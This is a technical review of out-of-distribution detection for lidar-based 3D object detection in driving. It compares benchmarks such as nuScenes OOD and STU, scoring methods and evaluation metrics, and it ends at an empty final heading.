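In image classification, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the training classes. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, pointed out that this definition fails for detectors. A detector also learns to ignore "background", so every object belongs either to a known class or to the background, and nothing would be OOD.

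They therefore defined OOD relative to the known classes alone, which gives six types of OOD object.

| Object | Detector draws a box | Detector draws no box |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, but unlike the training examples | Cyclist with a dog on his back | Person in a costume |
| Background, like the training examples | Common traffic cone boxed as a pedestrian | Common bush |
| Background, unlike the training examples | Uncommon bike rack boxed as a person | Uncommon object that the detector ignores |

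Huang and colleagues studied only the types that receive a box, arguing that background objects without one do not affect the detector's performance or later tasks. This makes sense for a bush beside the road, but the same category would include a fallen crate in the lane if the detector gave it no box. Their definition also covers objects that are not new to the detector, such as the common traffic cone.

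### Scores from a finished detector

For each box, a detector computes a raw number called a logit for each known class. With K known classes and logits l₁ to l_K, the simplest post-hoc score is the maximum softmax probability:

MSP = maxₖ [ exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ) ].

A high value means that one class clearly beats the others, which suggests a known object. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the largest logit itself, maxₖ lₖ, because softmax divides probability among similar classes and can make an ordinary object look unfamiliar. The energy score combines all the logits:

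E = −log Σₖ exp(lₖ).

Low energy suggests a known object. Unlike softmax, energy depends on how large the logits are as well as on the differences between them, which can matter for lidar. In an invented example, a distant car with few lidar points has logits of −3, −6 and −6, and a nearby stroller has logits of 1, 0.5 and −3. The car correctly appears more familiar by maximum softmax probability (0.91, against 0.62 for the stroller), but the stroller wrongly appears more familiar by energy (−1.5, against 2.9 for the car).

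Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that sparse and incomplete scans are a general difficulty for 3D methods, because the same kind of object can look very different from one scan to the next.

A normalising flow ignores the logits and works with the detector's internal features. It learns an invertible function g that turns the feature vectors f of known objects into samples from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a bell-shaped one. The probability density of a new feature vector is then

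log p(f) = log p_Z(g(f)) + log |det(∂g/∂f)|.

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around f. A low density suggests an unknown object.

### Testing with pasted objects

Huang and colleagues trained PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI. They pasted the lidar points of other objects into KITTI scans. Some of these objects came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and some were objects that KITTI's benchmark ignores. Others were KITTI background objects that the detector had misclassified as pedestrians, including a bike rack it detected as one with a confidence of 0.86. The rest were unusual vehicles from Waymo, such as diggers and scooters.

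The researchers pasted each object at its original distance from the sensor, to keep its point density plausible, but in a random direction from the sensor. They kept a pasted object only if the detector gave it a box with a confidence above 0.3. The table shows FPR95, which here is the share of unknown objects wrongly accepted when 95% of known objects are accepted.

| Source of the pasted objects | FPR95, maximum softmax (%) | FPR95, normalising flow (%) |
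|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| KITTI, ignored objects | 21.2 | 31.2 |
| KITTI, false detections | 36.4 | 16.3 |
| Waymo vehicles | 52.2 | 33.0 |
| All | 33.8 | 26.7 |

The normalising flow did best overall, but softmax did better on two of the four sources, so a different mix of objects could have changed which method came first. Huang and colleagues concluded that a vehicle may need to combine several methods.

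In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) objected to pasting objects into lidar scans. A real crate blocks the laser, so the scan has no points directly behind it, but pasting in a crate leaves those points in place. The intensity of the pasted points, meaning the strength of the reflected light, can also differ from that of the surrounding points. A method could react to these traces instead of to the unfamiliar object and do worse on a real road.

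Huang and colleagues adjusted the intensities to match KITTI's, though they listed realistic intensity as future work. They didn't simulate shadows because detectors are already trained on similar pasted objects, the extra cars that developers add to scans for variety. It is unclear how much the traces affected the results. The flow did best on false detections taken from KITTI itself, where intensities should match well, so intensity differences alone probably don't explain its success.

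### How nuScenes OOD is built

Kösel and colleagues avoided pasting by using labels that the nuScenes detection benchmark leaves out. The dataset has 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam lidar. The benchmark scores ten common classes, but annotators also labelled rarer ones. Kösel and colleagues treated nine of these rarer classes as unknown and tested on the 150 validation scenes.

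| Unknown class | Labelled objects in the validation scenes |
|---|---|
| Pushable or pullable object | 3,332 |
| Debris | 620 |
| Bicycle rack | 274 |
| Stroller | 131 |
| Police vehicle | 73 |
| Animal | 37 |
| Ambulance | 30 |
| Personal mobility device | 16 |
| Wheelchair | 0 |
| Total | 4,513 |

About 74% of the unknown objects are pushable or pullable items, such as bins and carts, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a detector finds animals or strollers. The unknown objects also include police vehicles and ambulances, which a detector could reasonably label as cars or trucks.

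There are fewer distinct objects than labels in the table. According to Deniz and Koçyiğit, annotators labelled two frames per second, for a total of 6,019 frames in the validation scenes. An object that stays in view for a whole scene can therefore be counted about 40 times, and all 37 animal labels could come from one animal.

Kösel and colleagues removed every training scene that contained an object from the nine classes, about 35% of the training data. If they had only deleted the labels, the detector would have learned to treat those objects as background. Removing the scenes only slightly lowered accuracy on known classes. CenterPoint, the lidar detector they used, reached an mAP of 54.1%, compared with 55.6% for the official version trained on all the data.

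The remaining scenes can still contain odd objects that belong to neither list. In one test scene, CenterPoint classified a signboard as a pedestrian, while the researchers' method correctly identified it as unknown. This correct result does not improve the method's benchmark score because nuScenes has no suitable label for the signboard.

To decide whether a box contains a known or unknown object, the benchmark matches it to a labelled object whose centre is less than 0.5 metres away on the ground plane. It ignores boxes without a match. Using centre distance instead of overlap helps with sparse lidar data, which may not show an object's full extent. However, a cart and the person pushing it can be very close together, so a box around one could match the other.

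### Training on rescaled cars and pedestrians

Kösel and colleagues' own method adds a small network to the finished detector. Training this network requires examples of unknown objects, but using the held-out classes would defeat the purpose of the test, so the researchers made artificial unknowns by distorting known objects.

They randomly selected half of the known objects with at least five lidar points and rescaled the length, width and height of each one independently. Each dimension had an 80% chance of shrinking to between 0.1 and 0.5 times its original size and a 20% chance of growing to between 1.5 and 3 times. For example, a car 4.6 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.7 high might become 1.4 metres long, 0.8 wide and 3.4 high. About half of the distorted objects shrink in all three dimensions, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

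For each box, the network takes three inputs: the detector's features at the box centre (f), the position, size and orientation of the box (b), and the logits with the predicted class (c). Its score is

s = σ(MLP([f, b, c])),

where MLP is a network with three layers and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 0 for ordinary objects and 1 for distorted ones. The combination lets the network notice contradictions, such as a "pedestrian" with an implausibly wide box. It adds only about 2 milliseconds to the detector's running time.

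### Results on nuScenes OOD

In the table, AUPR-E is the area under the precision-recall curve when unknown objects are the positive class. It measures how well a method finds unknown objects without flagging many known ones as unknown. Every method assigns scores to the same set of CenterPoint boxes.

| Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPR-E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 63.00 | 85.10 | 7.91 |
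| Maximum softmax | 44.60 | 88.87 | 13.74 |
| ODIN (softmax with rescaled logits) | 48.63 | 87.82 | 11.05 |
| Maximum logit | 55.85 | 85.89 | 10.02 |
| Energy | 73.80 | 82.15 | 5.27 |
| Normalising flow | 85.88 | 66.98 | 2.98 |
| Network trained on rescaled objects | 36.96 | 88.96 | 24.68 |

The new network has the lowest FPR95 and by far the highest AUPR-E, but its AUROC is almost the same as maximum softmax's, so it ranks a random known object against a random unknown one about as well as softmax does. Its advantage is at the cut-offs that matter most in practice, where it flags few known objects as unknown.

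The normalising flow performed best in the pasted-object test but worst here. The studies used different detectors, datasets and known classes, so this does not prove that pasting inflated its earlier result. Its AUROC here had a standard deviation of 13.4 points over five training runs, which suggests that it did not train reliably on this detector's features.

Softmax beat the maximum logit. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite on BDD-Anomaly, where AUROC was 92.6% for the maximum logit and 87.7% for softmax. The effect in the stroller example may be one reason, since energy and the maximum logit both depend on the size of the logits, which may vary with distance and point density. Kösel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

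### Most alarms would be false

An FPR95 of 36.96% means that the network catches about 63% of the unknown objects that have a matching box. This is less useful than it sounds because known objects outnumber unknown ones by about 45 to 1 in the validation scenes, where Kösel and colleagues count 204,528 known objects.

Suppose the detector drew a matching box around every object. A cut-off that accepts 95% of known objects would wrongly flag the other 5%:

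0.05 × 204,528 ≈ 10,226 false alarms.

The same cut-off would catch

(1 − 0.3696) × 4,513 ≈ 2,845 unknown objects.

The share of alarms that are right would be

2,845 / (2,845 + 10,226) ≈ 22%.

The class counts that Kösel and colleagues list add up to 187,528 known objects, 17,000 fewer than their printed total. With the smaller number, there would be 9,376 false alarms, and about 23% of all alarms would be correct.

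In either case, there would be more than 1.5 false alarms per labelled frame. This might be acceptable for software that selects recordings for people to review, but a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable. Better OOD scores would help less than the FPR95 figures suggest. At the same 5% rate of false alarms on known objects, maximum softmax would catch about 2,500 unknown objects, and 20% of its alarms would be correct. A method that caught 2,845 unknown objects could flag only 1.4% of the known ones if half its alarms were to be correct.

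AUPR-E also depends on how common unknown objects are. Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) tested a similar network on Argoverse 2 in *HD-OOD3D*. When they left out all scans without an unknown object, AUPR-E rose from 12.6% to 20.0% with no change to the network. They report that only about a quarter of the nuScenes validation scans contain an unknown object, so leaving out the rest could greatly affect results there.

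### Unknown objects that never get a box

Objects that the detector misses do not affect these scores, as in the camera benchmarks that Montoya and colleagues examined. Kösel and colleagues do not report how many of the 4,513 unknown objects had a matching box.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues measured how often their own CenterPoint detectors placed a box near known and unknown objects. They counted an object as matched if a box with a confidence above 0.3 had its centre within 2 metres of it. On nuScenes, only 12.9% of unknown objects had a match, compared with 45.0% of known ones. On Argoverse 2, whose point clouds are denser, the figures were 24.1% and 50.2%.

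If the nuScenes figures applied to Kösel and colleagues' detector, only about 582 of the 4,513 unknown objects would be scored. The network would catch about 367 of these, or 8% of all the unknown objects. About 93% of its alarms would be false, because the detector boxes known objects more often than unknown ones. These estimates are rough because Soum-Fontez and colleagues used different cut-offs. They also seem to have left unknown objects in the training scans without labels, so their detector may have learned to ignore objects that Kösel and colleagues' detector would box.

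By changing only the rules for which boxes count, Soum-Fontez and colleagues showed on Argoverse 2 that low recall can even make a method look better.

| Confidence cut-off | Matching distance | Unknown objects with a match (%) | Known objects with a match (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tested | 2.0 m | 38.9 | 55.4 | 84.9 | 62.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 26.2 | 50.6 | 88.6 | 51.1 |
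| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 11.7 | 42.4 | 91.4 | 38.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6 | 39.0 | 93.6 | 32.6 |

The strictest rules cut FPR95 by almost half compared with the loosest, but the score then covers fewer than 8% of the unknown objects, and those are presumably easier to judge. A developer who looked only at FPR95 would choose the settings that leave out the most unknown objects, so a published FPR95 means little without the share of unknown objects it covers. Soum-Fontez and colleagues recommend that future studies report the detector's recall and both cut-offs.

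Detectors can miss rare objects even after training on them. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports results for detectors trained on all 26 of Argoverse 2's evaluated classes. CenterPoint's AP was 67.6% for ordinary vehicles but only 3.9% for dogs and 0.5% for both strollers and wheelchairs. A newer detector, FSHNet, reached 34.5% for strollers. nuScenes OOD's base detector may therefore be unusually weak on small, rare objects, and a stronger one could change the results more than a better OOD score would.

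In other tests, missed objects lower the score. Liu and colleagues measure the average recall of 3D boxes regardless of class. Point-level methods such as *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) score each lidar point and do not need a box. The newest point-level benchmark, *DriveOSS* (2026), requires a method to assign each point to one of 19 known classes or mark it as an outlier.

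### Better examples of the unknown

Soum-Fontez and colleagues also tested whether distorted cars and pedestrians are good stand-ins for real unknown objects. On Argoverse 2 they treated 11 rare classes as unknown, including dogs, strollers, wheelchairs and school buses, and kept 15 as known. They then trained their network with different kinds of artificial unknowns.

| Training examples of unknown objects | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPR-E (%) |
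|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to features | 84.5 | 66.5 | 3.7 |
| Pasted furniture and other 3D models | 78.7 | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Mixtures of two objects | 72.4 | 72.1 | 7.4 |
| Rescaled known objects | 75.3 | 77.2 | 6.3 |
| Detector's five most confident unlabelled boxes | 68.2 | 81.9 | 8.8 |
| True labels of the unknown classes | 51.1 | 86.8 | 20.0 |

The best method without true labels takes the detector's five most confident boxes in each scan that don't overlap a known object and treats them as unknown. This uses real objects with real shadows, but it works only if unknown objects appear in the training scans and the detector already draws boxes around them. The method therefore gives up the strict separation that holding out whole scenes provides.

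The last row is more sobering. Even when the network trained on labelled examples of the very classes it would face, it still accepted half of the boxed unknown objects as known. Better artificial examples alone are thus unlikely to solve the problem for this detector. (Another table in the paper gives an AUROC of 88.6% for what appears to be the same setup, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.)

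Soum-Fontez and colleagues also claim an advantage over the earlier network from Kösel and colleagues, although that network had a better FPR95 of 43.2% when trained on the true labels. They argue that the earlier network harmed performance on known objects, because its AUPR with known objects as the positive class was only 70.5%, compared with 99.7% for theirs. The 70.5% figure is hard to explain, since about 98% of the labelled objects are known and even random scores should therefore give an AUPR near 98%.

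### ALOOD and the choice of detector

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) drops artificial unknowns. It uses CLIP's text encoder to turn descriptions such as "This object is a pedestrian" into vectors. During training, some descriptions also include the object's position, size and orientation. A small network learns to convert the detector's features for each known object into a vector close to the one for its description.

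On the road, the method compares v with a stored text vector tᵢ for each known class and computes

s = ‖v‖ · maxᵢ [ (v · tᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖tᵢ‖) ].

The fraction is the cosine similarity, and ‖v‖ is the length of the object's vector, which tends to differ between known and unknown objects. A low score suggests an unknown object. ALOOD doesn't need names for unknown classes, so it avoids the problem an open-vocabulary detector has when nobody has thought of the right word.

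The researchers tested it on two versions of CenterPoint, one that divides the point cloud into small 3D cells (voxels) and one that uses vertical columns (pillars).

| Method | FPR95, voxels (%) | AUROC, voxels (%) | AUPR-E, voxels (%) | FPR95, pillars (%) | AUROC, pillars (%) | AUPR-E, pillars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 44.60 | 88.87 | 13.74 | 45.99 | 90.44 | 19.26 |
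| Energy | 73.80 | 82.15 | 5.27 | 89.17 | 78.76 | 5.72 |
| Network trained on rescaled objects | 36.96 | 88.96 | 24.68 | 66.74 | 84.17 | 10.17 |
| ALOOD | 37.26 | 90.15 | 21.52 | 38.78 | 91.18 | 24.66 |

ALOOD and the rescaling network perform about equally well on the voxel detector. On the pillar detector, the rescaling network's FPR95 rises to 66.74%, much worse than plain softmax, while ALOOD's hardly changes. Kösel and colleagues suggest that the rescaling network did well on voxels partly because nuScenes has many small unknown objects, which resemble the network's shrunken training examples. That does not explain its poor result on pillars, since the test objects are the same. The network may have learned features specific to the voxel detector, or its settings may have needed tuning for the pillar detector.

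Language may contribute less to ALOOD's results than one would expect from its design. Without the box's position, size and orientation as input, ALOOD's FPR95 on the voxel detector was 46.39%, slightly worse than softmax. Adding these inputs reduced the FPR95 to 37.26%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing an object's appearance with its dimensions, which the rescaling network also does.

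At an FPR95 of 37.26%, ALOOD would have almost the same false-alarm problem as the rescaling network.

### Sorting objects by danger instead

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, criticised held-out tests because they limit the unknown objects to classes already in the dataset and reduce the variety of known objects. They built a simulated dataset in CARLA and gave up the distinction between known and unknown. Their detector, a modified BEVFusion, labels each object as "harmful" or "harmless" according to whether it lies in a zone ahead of the vehicle. The zone follows the steering angle and has a depth in metres of

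depth = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance,

with the speed in metres per second. An object can therefore be harmless at low speed but harmful at high speed.

The detector's mAP was 0.81 on familiar kinds of object and 0.72 on a test set that also contained 11 new kinds, including barrels, hay bales and cardboard boxes. On the new objects alone, mAP was 0.72 when only wrong labels on real objects counted against precision, and 0.50 when boxes that matched no object counted as well. Unlike FPR95 on nuScenes OOD, these scores drop when the detector misses an object.

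Training on a broad range of objects probably explains much of this success. The training data included more than 124,000 labels for static objects, so the detector had learned to box many things that a nuScenes detector learns to ignore. A hay bale may not differ much from the objects it was trained on. The simulation also used the same virtual sensors in training and testing, which removes much of the difficulty of real lidar data.

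## Objects placed on real roads: STU and earlier staged recordings

Some researchers put chairs, buckets and boxes on a road and drive towards them with a sensor vehicle. Like ordinary driving logs, these recordings capture real light and lidar returns, which a simulator only approximates. As in a simulator, the researchers choose the objects and know what they are, whereas rare objects appear in driving logs only by chance. A single approach also records each object at many distances.

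### Lost cargo on camera

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) published *Lost and Found*, the first public dataset devoted to small road hazards and lost cargo. They drove a stereo camera through 13 street settings, recorded 112 sequences and labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. The 37 types of obstacle include a wooden pallet and a soccer ball. They treated objects less than 5 centimetres high as harmless.

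Their detection method had no list of classes. For each small patch of the stereo images, it tested whether a road-like surface or an upright one explained the pixels better. Whether an obstacle had appeared in training therefore didn't matter, and only nine of the 35 objects in the test set are missing from the training set. The overlap with familiar objects became a problem when others used the recordings to test networks trained on Cityscapes, because Lost and Found includes people, which Cityscapes also contains. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) used a selection of 375 images without such familiar objects. It also added recordings from seven new scenes, since the original streets resemble those in Cityscapes.

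RoadObstacle21, one of two datasets in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, continued this approach in 2021. Its evaluation covers only the drivable area ahead, so unusual things beside the road don't affect a method's score. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) lists 382 test images from nine streets for RoadObstacle21. It also lists SOD, an earlier staged dataset whose lidar had only 16 beams.

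### Recording and labelling STU

For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues fitted a vehicle with eight cameras that together cover 360 degrees and a 128-beam lidar that scans ten times per second. They recorded 70 sequences with anomalies, their term for unexpected objects on the road. They staged 68 of these and recorded the other two in ordinary traffic during several hours of driving. One of the two shows a bucket on a highway.

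Four people staged the recordings on a quiet, low-speed road. A spotter at each end signalled when the road was clear. A third person placed the objects, and a fourth drove at 50 km/h or less. If a vehicle approached, the team stopped recording and removed the object at once. The objects included ladders, car seats, umbrellas, stuffed animals, a computer monitor and a surfboard.

Three annotators assigned each lidar point to one of three groups. "Inlier" covers the known classes, such as cars, road and buildings. "Outlier" covers anomalous objects, each with its own number so that evaluators can score whole objects as well as points. "Unlabeled" covers doubtful points and objects that appear in the training data without a class of their own, such as parking meters, utility boxes and lamps. Evaluators ignore these points.

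The annotators also used the predictions of early methods to find known objects they had missed. These methods often flagged objects like parking meters, so the annotators marked them as unlabeled. This is fair to the methods, since their training didn't define whether a parking meter is normal, but a vehicle would still have to deal with the alarms.

The 19 validation sequences contain 1,960 scans and the 51 test sequences contain 8,022. At ten scans per second, an average sequence lasts about 14 seconds. Nekrasov and colleagues keep the test labels private and score submissions themselves, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test set.

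The annotators labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away, but the benchmark counts only points within 50 metres and objects with at least five points. The main training set, SemanticKITTI, has no labels beyond 50 metres. These limits exclude many of the hardest objects, including any that a vehicle at highway speed would need to detect early.

### Must a test object be absent from training?

Nekrasov and colleagues define an anomaly as a potentially dangerous object that is not in the training data. They therefore checked the miscellaneous "other-object" class in their training sets and the debris and pushable-object classes in nuScenes, then chose objects that appear in none of them. They object that CODA's cones and barriers may also occur in training sets, which they consider acceptable for testing open-set segmentation but contrary to the purpose of anomaly segmentation. Mosco, Fusaro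 and Pretto (2026) make the same objection in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*.

The argument for CODA's looser rule is that a vehicle must also handle objects that appeared in its training data rarely or only as background. A test without such objects can't show whether a detector has learned to ignore them. Familiar objects can also be hazards. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) point out that a fallen tree belongs to a known class, vegetation, and is dangerous because of where it lies.

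STU's rule tests whether a method responds to an object about which its training gave it no information. A researcher who claims that a method generalises to unknown objects needs a test like this. CODA's rule tests how well a detector with ordinary training data handles rare objects on the road, which makes it more useful to a developer who wants to know what a particular vehicle will miss.

It is also hard to guarantee that the anomalies are absent from a model's training data, because the audit covered driving datasets but not the web images that many camera models learn from. The distinction between anomalies and ignored objects can also be very fine. STU counts indoor garbage bins as anomalies but labels outdoor ones "other-object", which evaluators ignore, and the two may look almost the same in a sparse point cloud.

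*DriveOSS* defines outliers more by location. It includes any object outside its 19 known classes that stands on or immediately beside the drivable surface, but excludes permanent fixtures farther away, such as bus shelters. This definition is closer to what a driver cares about, but it means a test outlier can resemble an object that appeared unlabeled in the training scans.

### Baselines on the test set

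Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five methods from image research to Mask4Former-3D, a network that groups lidar points into masks and classifies each mask. They trained it on SemanticKITTI, rural recordings from a similar vehicle, and one anomaly-free sequence recorded for STU.

FPR95 here is the share of normal points flagged at the cut-off that catches 95% of anomalous points, the reverse of the version used on nuScenes OOD. Panoptic quality (PQ) scores whole objects. A predicted group of points matches a real object if their IoU, counted in points, exceeds 0.5. With TP matches, FP unmatched predictions and FN unmatched real objects,

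PQ = (mean IoU of the matches) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN).

| Method | What makes a point look anomalous | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | AP (%) | PQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | Three separately trained networks are uncertain or disagree | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 | 8.81 |
| Void Classifier | It resembles the unlabelled objects in training | 85.99 | 78.60 | 3.92 | 6.91 |
| MaxLogit | No known class gets a high logit | 84.53 | 81.49 | 0.95 | 1.77 |
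| RbA | No predicted mask claims it | 66.38 | 100.00 | 0.81 | 2.69 |
| MC Dropout | The output varies when parts of the network switch off at random | 61.51 | 82.37 | 0.11 | 1.86 |

All five methods depend on uncertainty in the network's predictions, which often show none. In one scene, the network classified a chair on the road as "other-vehicle" with high confidence. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that familiar surroundings make the network more confident about the strange object. Deep Ensemble performs best, probably because three networks are less likely to all make the same mistake with high confidence.

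On the validation set, four image methods applied to the front camera reached an AP of 27% to 37%, while none of the lidar baselines exceeded 7%. The image results cover only the part of the scene that this camera sees, and these methods still had an FPR95 of 62% to 78%.

### Why AUROC is high and AP is low

A typical STU scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen are anomalous. *ReinSeg* (2026) reports 87,499 anomalous points out of 193,879,969 in the validation set, or about 45 per scan.

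Take a scan with 50 anomalous points in 100,000. Deep Ensemble's FPR95 of 58.05% means that a cut-off low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous points also flags about 58,000 normal ones:

0.5805 × 99,950 ≈ 58,000.

Fewer than one in a thousand flagged points would be anomalous. An AUROC of 86.74% sounds much better, but it means that an average anomalous point still has 13.26% of the normal points ranked above it:

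(1 − 0.8674) × 99,950 ≈ 13,250.

AP is a more useful measure than AUROC on STU because only AP takes into account how many normal points there are. If a scan had 50 anomalous points and 500 normal points ranked above them, precision would stay below 10%, although those 500 points are only 0.5% of the scan.

### Relative Energy Learning

Energy scores may depend on an object's distance as well as on whether it is known. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (REL) addresses this by comparing two groups of logits for the same point. With K known classes, a small added network outputs 2K logits. The first K represent the known classes, and the other K serve as evidence against them. The score is

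ΔE = log [ Σ exp(negative logits) / Σ exp(positive logits) ].

A positive value means the evidence for "unknown" is stronger. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies both sums by the same factor, so ΔE does not change.

The negative logits need examples to learn from. A procedure called Point Raise makes them out of the road surface:

1. It picks a random road point and collects its neighbours within 25 to 75 centimetres.
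2. It pulls these points towards the sensor, moving the farthest ones most. In a patch between 10 and 11 metres away, the farthest point moves to about 10.5 metres.
3. It raises each point by a random height between 25 and 75 centimetres and labels the cluster as unknown.

Without the pull, raising a flat patch would only produce a floating slab. The pull compresses the patch so that it looks more like an upright object. Training then lowers ΔE for normal points and increases it for raised ones, giving each raised point 100 times the weight because there are so few of them.

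On the STU test set, REL reached an AUROC of 96.26%, an FPR95 of 21.69% and an AP of 10.17%. In the example scan, it would flag about 21,700 normal points at 95% recall, down from 58,000 with Deep Ensemble. This is a large improvement, but most alarms would still be false. Much of the gain depends on the artificial objects created by Point Raise. Validation AP was 10.68% with these objects and 1.52% when the researchers trained on unlabelled objects instead.

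### Neural Distribution Prior

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised test AP to 61.31%. They illustrate why the task matters with an ordinary network that labels an armchair on the road as "road". This error is more dangerous than mistaking the chair for a vehicle, because a planner would treat the space as free.

The NDP method makes artificial unknowns with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. It selects a patch of road with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres, computes the noise across it and raises the 30% of points with the highest values by up to 40 centimetres. It then labels the largest connected cluster as unknown. Neighbouring points rise by similar amounts, so they form an irregular bump that meets the road, whereas Point Raise leaves a gap of at least 25 centimetres. This may make NDP's examples more realistic,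 although neither procedure removes the points that a real object would hide.

The basic score again uses positive and negative logits:

S = log [ Σ exp(all logits) / Σ exp(positive logits) ].

This equals log(1 + exp(ΔE)), which increases with ΔE, so for the same logits it ranks points in the same order as REL. Unlike REL, S is never negative, so NDP can multiply it by a weight of 1 or more to make a point look more suspicious.

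The weight corrects for uneven training data. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of SemanticKITTI's points, while many classes, including bicycles, each make up less than 1%, so the network's confidence is not comparable across classes. NDP learns a table of typical output patterns, the "distribution prior" of its name. For each point, an attention module compares the logits with this table to compute the weight. If the exponentials of the positive logits sum to 5 and those of the negative logits to 20, then S = log(25 / 5) ≈ 1.6, and a weight of 2 would raise the score to 3.2.

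NDP also trains the network to give unlabelled training objects at least a 0.9 probability of being unknown, with no penalty once the probability reaches 0.9.

| Version of NDP | FPR95 (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on unlabelled objects | 22.51 | 2.09 |
| Raised points and unlabelled objects, both treated as certainly unknown | 8.28 | 11.03 |
| Full method without the learned weight | 3.02 | 58.69 |
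| Full method without unlabelled objects | 1.92 | 67.10 |
| Full method | 1.43 | 74.24 |

The learned weight adds about 16 points of AP, but NDP does far better than REL even without it. The choice of training examples matters more. Treating unlabelled objects as definite unknowns reduces AP to 11%, probably because the network then concentrates on a few repeated objects such as garbage bins and lamps. NDP also gives artificial unknowns 10,000 times the weight of normal points, compared with 100 times in REL, which may explain some of the difference in performance.

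NDP's FPR95 on the test set is 3.30%, so catching 95% of the anomalous points in the example scan would still flag about 3,300 normal ones. NDP's high AP means many anomalous points rank near the top, so a stricter cut-off could catch those with far fewer false alarms.

### Distance and the newest scores

Mosco and colleagues trained their method, LIDO, without artificial anomalies. It learns a compact cluster of features for each known class and detects anomalies as points that fit none of the clusters. Its test AP was 14.99%, with an FPR95 of 34.29%. The AP is lower than NDP's, but LIDO was trained only on SemanticKITTI, which has no data from STU's sensor.

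LIDO's validation results fall sharply with distance. AP is 44.07% between 10 and 20 metres, 5.51% between 20 and 30, and 0.02% between 40 and 50. Some of this drop probably reflects how AP is calculated, since distant objects return fewer points and the imbalance gets worse. The drop still matters for safety, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during a one-second reaction and roughly another 14 under hard braking, so it can't stop in time for an object recognised at 20 metres. Li, Xiang and colleagues don't report NDP's results by distance, so it is unclear at what distances its advantage holds.

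Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, report the best results so far, with an AP of 90.03% and an FPR95 of 0.08% on the validation set. Their method, RGDB, has two branches. One learns to reconstruct the features of normal scenes and treats poorly reconstructed points as possible anomalies. The other recognises known classes and learns from artificial anomalies. The researchers create some of these by shortening the original laser rays as if they had hit a box, cylinder or other solid, which hides whatever lies behind it. RGDB also uses up to four earlier scans, which helps when an object returns only a few points per scan.

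In the example scan, an FPR95 of 0.08% amounts to about 80 false points for 47 or 48 correct ones. This would be a remarkable improvement if it held on the test set, but earlier methods scored much lower there than on the validation set. NDP's AP fell from 74.24% to 61.31%, and LIDO's from 27.53% to 14.99%. The validation labels are public and cover only 19 sequences, so researchers can easily tune their methods to them.

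### From suspicious points to 3D boxes

Point-level methods don't need boxes, but a planner that works with separate objects needs the points in groups. REL and NDP form these groups with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense neighbourhoods. The published scores show how many false objects result. If R is the share of real objects found and Q is the fraction TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN), the number of false objects per real one is

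2R / Q − R − 1.

| Method, STU test set | Real objects found (%) | False objects per 100 real ones | PQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 26.14 | about 2,330 | 1.77 |
| Deep Ensemble | 16.75 | about 204 | 8.81 |
| REL | 33.98 | about 450 | 9.71 |
| NDP | 25.58 | about 38 | 24.99 |

NDP finds a smaller share of the objects than REL, and no more than MaxLogit. Its PQ is much higher because it produces far fewer false objects. A method can reach an AP of 61% while finding only a quarter of the objects because AP is calculated over points, not objects, so an object with 300 points has as much influence as 60 objects with five points each. Some of the missed objects may also have been partly detected, since a group that covers less than half of an object counts as both a miss and a false object.

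Better grouping can help. Jiang and colleagues grow groups from the most suspicious points, using a trained network to decide which neighbouring points belong to the object. Their validation PQ is 60.52%, compared with 38.63% for NDP, although better point scores must account for some of the gain.

Even with a perfect group of points, a method must still estimate the hidden side of an object whose usual size it doesn't know before it can draw a 3D box. STU labels only the visible points, so it can't test this step. Those points may be enough for braking, since they mark the object's nearest surface, but they aren't enough for forecasting its movement or steering closely around it.

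Staged camera data show a similar gap between marking pixels and detecting objects. CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) relabelled the test images of Lost and Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan for object detection. In December 2024, its three listed entries scored 36.22, 11.14 and 1.24. The lowest-scoring entry is listed as Mask2Anomaly, which had one of the better pixel-based results on STU's front camera.

A simpler approach is to treat anything that rises above the road as an obstacle, whether or not it is unusual. Nekrasov and colleagues tried a standard ground-removal program on STU. It worked well at close range, but at longer range and on uneven roads it often detected obstacles that weren't there or removed real objects along with the ground.

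### What staging leaves out

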